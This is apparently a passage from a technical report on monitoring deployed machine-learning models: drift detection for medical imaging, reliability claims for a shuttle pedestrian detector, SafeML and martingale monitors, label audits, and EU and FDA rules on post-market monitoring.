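The features can change without any effect on the scores. The final layer multiplies the features h by weights W and adds constants b. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

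W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b.

For example, if a score is three times one feature plus another, raising the first feature by 1 and lowering the second by 3 leaves the score the same. Badea and colleagues made six such changes. The feature test raised an alarm for all six, and the score test raised none. The feature alarms were correct because the features had changed, but the predictions stayed the same.

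On the altered images, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score test in 52%. False-alarm rates on unaltered images were 3% to 7%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the features lay in directions that do not affect the final layer's outputs for these five findings.

However, the feature test can miss changes that the score test detects. In a further experiment with two other neural networks, Badea and colleagues moved all five scores by the same amount. The four larger changes made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The score test detected all four, and the feature test detected none.

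To see which signals predict harm, the researchers fitted a regression to one classifier's results on nine kinds of alteration, then used it to predict how much the tenth kind harmed the other classifier. The next table gives the regression's error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm, so a value below 1 means the regression is more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is not.

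| Signal | Worse Brier score | Lower AUROC | Lower F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in average score | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Kernel distance between scores | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Kernel distance between features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Error estimator with threshold | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The best signal for one kind of harm can be the worst for another. A change in average probability predicts a worse Brier score well, partly because both are calculated from the same probabilities, but it predicts losses of AUROC and F1 worse than guessing. The distance between features shows the opposite pattern. Only the Brier comparison was part of the planned statistical analysis, so the AUROC and F1 columns are weaker evidence. The error estimator's poor results on the Brier score may be specific to this estimator, which explained less than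 10% of the variation in errors.

Both classifiers also had average AUROCs (0.73 and 0.71) below the 0.75 minimum that Badea and colleagues had set. The researchers kept the classifiers but narrowed their own claims. The two networks in the further experiment exceeded 0.75 and gave the same result when the features changed but the scores didn't. None of the 30 alterations represents a new disease or a different group of patients, so the detection rates don't apply to events such as the pandemic.

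### Four systems in clinical use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models that doctors were using, over 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during this time. The retrospective analysis uses records from one large healthcare organization. None of the models reads chest X-rays, though one of them, System D, uses measurements from CT and MR scans.

The three numbers in each of the last two columns refer to validation, the first six months of use, and the time after that.

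| System | Typical wait for labels | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

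A calibration slope of 1 means predicted risks are spread out correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. In Systems A and B, the slope fell clearly in the first six months while AUROC hardly changed. By the later period, when System A predicted a 50% risk, the actual risk was about 41%. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem later. The pattern is less clear in System D, because its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months.

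Calibration gives an earlier sign than AUROC, but measuring either requires labels. The earliest signs available without labels were missing inputs and late data. In Systems A and B, for example, recent vital signs or laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when the model made its prediction. Kopanitsa found that these gaps appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration. The standardized regression coefficients between missing inputs and the calibration slope ranged from −0.21 to −0.42, compared with −0.03 to −0.06 for changes in patient demographics.

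These are associations in four systems, and gradual trends can coincide without one causing the other. Kopanitsa doesn't report how many false alarms a monitor based on missing inputs would raise. Such a monitor also wouldn't detect a new disease in a complete, sharp X-ray.

Labels can be misleading even when they are available. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors treat the patient in time, the record shows no deterioration, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

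### A simulated monitoring service

A hospital may use AI tools from several companies but lack the staff to build a monitor for each. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a shared service at two British hospital trusts. The service is federated, meaning each hospital processes its own images and sends only summary results to a central dashboard. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

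The team simulated deployment by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, and recruiting readers to review the results. The service monitored the images, the tools' outputs and the readers' agreement with the tools.

The image monitor marked 78 of the 898 images at the first site as outliers. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the outliers had quality problems, although the causes they list account for only 66 of them (85%). Poor positioning was the most common cause, followed by implants or medical devices and image artifacts. The researchers set the threshold using these same images, slightly above the level that the most unusual 10% exceeded. The monitor would therefore flag nearly 10% of them in any case, so the number of outliers is not itself evidence of drift.

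The service used CUSUM charts on the outputs to detect whether the odds of a positive finding had doubled or halved, after allowing for age and sex. Four findings triggered alarms, three with one tool and one with the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for the number of charts. With 40 findings and two charts for each, chance alone would produce four alarms on average.

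Four readers at each site reviewed 18 images in each of ten sessions over three months and either accepted or rejected the tool's findings. Agreement stayed at around 72% at one site, while at the other the fitted model implies a rise from about 70% to 83%. The readers there may have learned when to trust the tool or stopped checking it carefully. Luis and colleagues note that without correct labels, agreement rates can't be used to tell which explanation is right. No reader's CUSUM chart crossed its alarm limit.

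The simulation's platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team tried to extract the second site's data too late, so all image and output results come from the first site. In clinical use, a 30-day limit could be shorter than the wait for labels, which was up to eight weeks for Kopanitsa's System C. Staff could then learn of a mistake after the platform has deleted the data they need to investigate it.

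### What staff can check after an alarm

A simple check is whether the right images still reach the model. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own radiology algorithms. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-scan algorithm there whose weekly number of runs fell to zero. Someone had changed the text that describes a type of scan, so the software no longer forwarded those scans to the algorithm. The monitoring team found the cause by asking the technologists who operate the scanners. None of the 17 algorithms reads chest X-rays, but a chest X-ray model can stop receiving images in the same way.

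Staff can then look for changes in equipment. The Mayo Clinic's monitor raises an alert when images come from a new scanner model or when a setting falls outside its previous range. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a retrospective study of breast ultrasound, found that some models still worked with updated software while others generalized poorly. To check whether equipment caused the drift, staff can repeat the drift test separately for each scanner. If only the images from one updated machine have changed, the update is a likely cause.

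A changed case mix would show up in age, hospital site, or the share of inpatients and intensive-care patients. If the drift alarm disappears when staff compare only similar patients from before and after, the mix probably explains it. If the alarm remains, the images have changed within those groups, as they would with a new disease. Smaller groups make the test less powerful, though, so the alarm's disappearance is only weak evidence that the case mix caused it.

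Missing fields need a separate check because software may fill them with default values. Staff can count how often each expected field is empty and measure how old the data are when the model makes its prediction. A sudden rise in either on one ward suggests a broken connection or a new way of recording data, and fixing that problem may be better than retraining the model.

These checks can explain an alarm, but only labels can show whether the model is making more mistakes. Hospitals can get labels by asking radiologists to reread a sample of images. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a continuing audit in which radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that a tool has classified as normal, which nobody would otherwise look at again. The sample has to be large enough to catch rare mistakes. If the tool misses disease in 1% of the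 images it classifies as normal, a random sample of 200 of them has a 13% chance of containing no missed case.

The sample must also match the current patient mix. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its patient mix. The audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix has since reversed, the true rate is 18.8%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that drift detection is useful even where labels are available, because a hospital can use it to learn when to change its sample.

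The response depends on which checks find a problem. If the features have changed but the outputs haven't, Badea and colleagues recommend checking the equipment, image processing and source of the data before withdrawing the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly advises finding the cause before retraining. For a new disease, the rereading form also needs space for findings outside the model's list. A radiologist who can only tick the original 14 findings would mark a COVID-19 X-ray as an ordinary lung opacity, and the audit would count the model's answer as correct.

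## Deciding when a reliability claim must be tested again

If a model's owner has promised a maximum failure rate, an alarm also raises the question of whether that promise still holds. Suppose a company runs shuttle buses in one city and claims, with 95% confidence, that their pedestrian detector fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. A demand is one encounter with a pedestrian, and a failure is an encounter in which the detector misses the person. The shuttles have 5,000 encounters a day. The claim applies to a stated operational profile, which is the mix of places, weather and times of day in which the shuttles drive.

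A detector with failure rate p passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company needs enough tests that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2.

Supporting the claim therefore requires 2,995 failure-free tests on encounters drawn at random from the operational profile. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300, provided the allowance is set in advance. Even a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

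The claim also depends on what counts as a demand. Bastani (2021), in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, distinguishes a guarantee over all images from a guarantee over only those that contain a person. Suppose 5% of camera images contain a pedestrian and the detector misses 2% of these. Its failure rate over all images is 0.1%, because every image without a pedestrian counts as a success. The company's claim uses the stricter count, which includes only images with pedestrians, and finding 2,995 of them takes about 60,000 random images. Neither count limits false alarms, since a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would have no failures under either.

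### What the claim assumes

The tests support the claim only under the assumptions in the next table.

| Assumption | Can the company check it without new labels? |
|---|---|
| The detector, cameras and image processing are the same as in the tests | Yes, from software versions, settings and equipment records |
| The encounters in use follow the operational profile | In part, with drift tests |
| The test encounters were independent | In part, from the times and places of the recordings |
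| The labels in the tests were correct | No |
| The same image still has the same correct label | No |

It is easy to mistake video frames for independent samples. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 consecutive frames cover only about 100 seconds of driving and may show the same few people throughout.

The last assumption fails if, for example, the company starts counting electric scooter riders as pedestrians. The images don't change, so a label-free monitor can't detect the new definition, just as it couldn't detect the imitated card purchases.

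### Why silence cannot renew the claim

Label-free accuracy estimates are too imprecise to verify a failure-rate limit of 0.1%. Average thresholded confidence had its smallest benchmark error, 0.8 percentage points, on natural ImageNet shifts. If an estimate of 99.9% accuracy is off by that much, the true failure rate could be 0.9%, nine times the limit.

Drift tests have a similar difficulty. Suppose 1% of encounters start to involve a new kind of mobility scooter, and the detector misses 90% of the riders. The failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, but the inputs hardly change, as with the new kind of fraud. To detect the change, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need at least about 37,000 encounters in each sample, which is more than a week of driving.

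The evidence from an alarm and from silence can be put into numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the failure rate has passed the limit since the last check. The monitor detects 80% of such rises and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then

probability of a rise after an alarm = 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%,

probability of a rise after silence = 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

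The 2.3% figure assumes that the monitor has 80% power. If the error rate rises without any change in the inputs, the monitor's power equals its false-alarm rate, and the probability of a rise given no alarm is still 10%. The company can't measure the monitor's power against shifts it has never seen, so it can't renew the claim just because there was no alarm, although an alarm would still be a reason to doubt the claim.

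### When the mix of encounters changes

A change in the inputs can weaken the claim even if the detector has never failed. Suppose 10% of encounters in the operational profile happen at night, so about 300 of the 2,995 tests took place at night and 2,695 by day. A new late-night service then raises the share of night encounters to 40%.

With no failures in either group, the tests rule out, at 95% confidence, any pair of failure rates for which

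2,695 × day rate + 300 × night rate > 3.

The failure rate could still be 1% at night and zero by day. With the old mix, the overall failure rate would then be 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%, as claimed. With the new mix it would be 0.4 × 1% = 0.4%, so the same tests now support only a bound four times as high.

The company can bring the bound back to 0.1% without repeating all the tests. It needs about 900 more failure-free night tests, provided the failure rates within each group haven't changed. If it had started with 600 failure-free night tests instead of 300, the night failure rate could be at most 0.5%, and the share of night encounters could double to 20% before the overall bound passed 0.1%. For conditions it can recognize, the company can thus derive the alarm limit from the reliability claim instead of from a significance level.

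### SafeML

Many changes don't fit into groups as simple as day and night. SafeML, a monitoring method from safety engineering, compares whole distributions of features and turns the result into a decision about whether to trust the model. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, introduced it, and later work added further details. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, store the distribution of every feature for each class in the training data.
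2. In use, collect a batch of inputs and sort them by the class the model predicts.
3. Measure the distance between the stored and new distributions, for example with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic or the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, trust the model. If it is slightly above, collect more data. If it is far above, take another action, such as handing control to a person.

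Aslansefat and colleagues also converted the distances into accuracy estimates, with mixed results. On an artificial data set whose two classes no straight line can separate, a linear classifier averaged 59% accuracy, but five distance measures gave estimates between 76% and 99%. For four other classifiers, with accuracies of about 99% or higher, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was 5.6 to 6.9 percentage points too low. Errors this large may be acceptable for detecting a gross failure, but not for checking a limit of 0.1%.

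The original method left the user to choose the batch size and the threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (*Keep your Distance*, 2022) proposed a way to set both and tried it in a driving simulator, with a model that classified driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. A power calculation gave a minimum of 91 samples. They added a 30% margin and used batches of 120 frames, which the simulator produced in four seconds. They started the threshold at the distance between misclassified cases and the training data, then raised it in small steps and counted the right and wrong alarms at each step.

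This procedure separates very bad batches from good ones. Farhad and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if the model had misclassified every frame in the batch, and as false if it had classified 80% correctly. A 1% failure rate means an average of only 1.2 failures in a batch of 120 pedestrian encounters, which would hardly ever trigger an alarm with a threshold set this way. Neighboring frames are also so alike that 120 of them carry less information than the power calculation assumes. Performance was much worse with a simulated driver who ignored traffic signs and speed limits than with a moderate one.

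In a second test, on photographs of German traffic signs, the classifier made too few mistakes to analyze. Farhad and colleagues therefore left one kind of sign out of its training, and most of the mistakes then came from that sign. The distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications, but this mainly shows that they can detect an unfamiliar class. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

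### Finding the cause of a shift

The company's response should depend on the cause. A dirty camera needs cleaning, but a new district may require new training data. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) diagnose the cause by running several monitors at once on different parts of a system. A martingale is the balance of a gambler in a fair game, such as one who bets on a rise in the error rate.

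In each monitor, a small neural network receives two samples and predicts which is newer. Without drift, it is right half the time. A correct prediction multiplies the balance by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so the average multiplier without drift is 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the balance reaches 100. Without drift, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. A network that is always right reaches 100 after 13 predictions, and one that is right 80% of the time takes about 26.

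Hindy and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the center of a runway. One monitor received the camera images and the other received the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centerline. When they added noise to the images, the image monitor raised an alarm after about 16 steps on average and the position monitor after 26. At a new airport, the position monitor raised an alarm after 16 steps and the image monitor after 23. Because both monitors raised an alarm in each case, the diagnosis depends on which did so first. It was correct in every trial for these two shifts.

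Choosing the right repair made a large difference. The next table gives the mean squared error in the aircraft's estimated position and heading, which was 0.17 before the shift.

| Shift | No repair | Retraining on all data equally | Wrong repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right repair for the noisy camera was a new sensor, and the right repair for the new airport was retraining with more weight on recent data. Each repair was wrong for the other problem, and a new sensor did almost nothing at the new airport.

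Hindy and colleagues also compared repairs after alarms with scheduled maintenance, which makes repairs at fixed intervals. With one shift per 100 steps on average, maintenance every 100 steps led to 5.6 crashes in 1,000 steps, while repairs after alarms led to none. Maintenance every 50 steps gave a lower average error than alarms did, but still led to 3.8 crashes because some shifts began just after a repair. The researchers had prepared both a monitor and a repair for the shifts they tested. An unanticipated cause could set off either monitor first.

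Neither monitor uses labels, so neither can detect a changed relation between inputs and labels. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) pairs a martingale on the inputs with one on labeled cases. For each new labeled case, the second martingale uses the share of reference cases with a larger error, with importance weights that make the reference cases resemble the new inputs. If only the input mix has changed and the weights are right, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a gambler can't expect to profit from betting on small ones. Such a bet multiplies the gambler's balance by 1.45 if the share is 0.05 and by 0.6 if it is 0.9.

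| Alarm on inputs | Alarm on labeled cases | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The input mix has changed, and the weights correct for it |
| Yes | Yes | The inputs have changed too much for the weights |
| No | Yes | The relation between inputs and labels has changed |

In the second row, the relation may also have changed, since the two alarms together don't rule that out. In the third, the input monitor may have missed a small change.

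With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the labeled martingale detected concept shifts in three data sets after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labeled cases. The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803. But the two tests have different aims. The martingale in *WATCH* can also grow when the model's errors become smaller, so an alarm doesn't prove that the failure rate has passed a limit. Prinster and colleagues have since added a missing assumption to their general theorem, but their test for covariate shift satisfies it.

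### From an alarm to a new test

Deciding when to retest requires several signals, each with its own time window and limit. For the shuttles, the company could check software versions and camera faults continuously, because a single mismatch is enough to act on. Each day, it could compare the shares of night, rain and each district with those in the operational profile, using limits derived from the claim. A drift test on image features needs far more data, so the company could run it weekly on about 35,000 encounters.

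The vehicle itself has to react within seconds. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) designed such a reaction for a simulated convoy of vehicles that read speed signs. They used a Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence into probabilities. From the recognized sign, speed, distance, sensor quality and a SafeML result, the network assigns one of six states, ranging from normal operation through caution and braking to a fallback mode that doesn't rely on sign recognition.

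Their SafeML check flags an input if any of its three color channels has a p-value of 1% or less. This could flag up to 3% of familiar inputs, or 150 of the shuttles' encounters a day. A vehicle can afford to slow down that often, but the company can't retest its detector each time. It needs a slower set of responses for the claim:

| Finding | Response | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A signal passes its limit | Check cameras, software and missing data | Stands while staff check |
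| No fault explains the alarm | Label 300 random encounters | Under review |
| The problem is confined to one condition, such as night | Stop driving in that condition | Restricted to the other conditions |
| The sample contains two or more failures, or staff can't confine the problem | Stop relying on the detector | Withdrawn until a full retest |

Staff must draw the 300 encounters from all recorded driving. If they look only at pedestrians the detector reported, they will find no misses.

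If all 300 encounters are free of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is evidence against a rise to 1% or more, but a detector with a failure rate of 0.5% would still have no failures 22% of the time. One failure is inconclusive, because a detector at the limit has a 26% chance of at least one. Two or more failures would occur only 3.7% of the time at the limit, but 80% of the time at a failure rate of 1%.

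Restricting a system's use reduces the number of tests that support its reliability claim. If the shuttles stop driving at night, the 300 night tests no longer count, and the remaining 2,695 day tests support a bound of 0.11%. The company needs another 300 failure-free day tests to claim 0.1% again.

A repair can also invalidate a reliability claim. After retraining, the company has a different detector, and the old tests don't apply to it. They also stop applying if software starts to clean up the images before they reach the detector. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, recommend making such corrections, for example removing noise, rather than having the model stop making decisions whenever its inputs shift. They argue that stopping is too cautious, since many shifts do no harm, and dangerous where no person can take over. They also propose monitoring safety directly, for example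 by predicting whether a vehicle will come too close to an obstacle. Such a monitor must remain accurate after the shift. If its only information about pedestrians comes from the detector, it will miss the pedestrians that the detector misses.

### What a threshold costs

Weekly tests at the 5% level produce an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. If staff label 300 encounters after each alarm, the false ones use 780 labels a year. A stricter limit saves most of this work but delays real alarms. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of missed pedestrians rises from 5 a day to 50. Failing to notice this for ten days adds 10 × 45 = 450 expected failures.

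To compare thresholds, suppose the rise begins just after a weekly test and shifts the test statistic by 2.5 standard deviations in the direction the test checks.

| Level of each weekly test | False alarms a year | Chance of detection each week | Average delay | Added failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 80% | 9 days | 390 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 57% | 12 days | 550 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 28% | 25 days | 1,130 |

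Moving from the 5% to the 1% level avoids about 2.1 false alarms a year but adds about 160 failures each time such a rise occurs, or 32 a year if it occurs once in five years. The 5% level is then better unless a false alarm is worse than about 15 missed pedestrians. A miss does not always lead to a collision, because other sensors may detect the person, but few companies would accept the extra misses to save 300 labels.

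The calculation assumes that the rise is visible in the inputs. If it isn't, the delay depends only on chance and on how often someone collects labels.

### Scheduled label audits

The company therefore also needs to label a random sample at regular intervals, whether or not there has been an alarm. Labeling 58 encounters a week would give it 3,016 labels in a year, enough to support the original claim if none is a failure. But the bound applies to the year's average failure rate, so it can hide a recent rise.

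To find such a rise sooner, the company can review the labels every four weeks, with 232 encounters in each review. If two or more failures trigger an alarm, the chance of an alarm at each review is 2.3% when the failure rate is at the limit, which means about 0.3 false alarms a year. The chance is about 67% when the failure rate is 1%. If the rise starts just after a review, detection takes about six weeks on average, much longer than with a drift test that works. But the audit detects a rise just as well when the images look the same as before.

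Prediction-powered estimates could reduce the number of human labels needed if a second detector caught most of the first one's misses. Without these estimates, the company needs 2,995 labeled encounters with no failures each time it wants to fully renew the claim. It also has to decide how long a claim can last before those labels are too old to count.

### Rules on monitoring and reassessment

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems after sale. According to Agent Liability EU's summary, *EU AI Act Article 72*, an organization must systematically monitor the system's performance, collect data from real use and feed them back into its risk management. The summary describes a continuing process and gives no failure rate or drift score that would require a new test.

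The duty doesn't cover every product. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the EU's amendment to the Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 72 isn't one of them. Those laws include the approval rules for motor vehicles, so a pedestrian detector in a road vehicle would normally fall outside Article 72.

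Section A of the same annex covers products such as toys and lifts. Article 72 has applied to high-risk AI in these products since 2 August 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* (2026). A compliance brief from Tech Jacks Solutions instead gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the Act's high-risk rules on Annex I products.

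The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked how companies and hospitals decide when to re-evaluate AI-enabled devices in clinical use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) was open for replies until 1 December 2025. The FDA asked what triggers "additional assessments and more intensive evaluation" and how organizations define and respond to a loss of performance. It proposed no numerical limit for either and stated that the request is neither draft nor final guidance.
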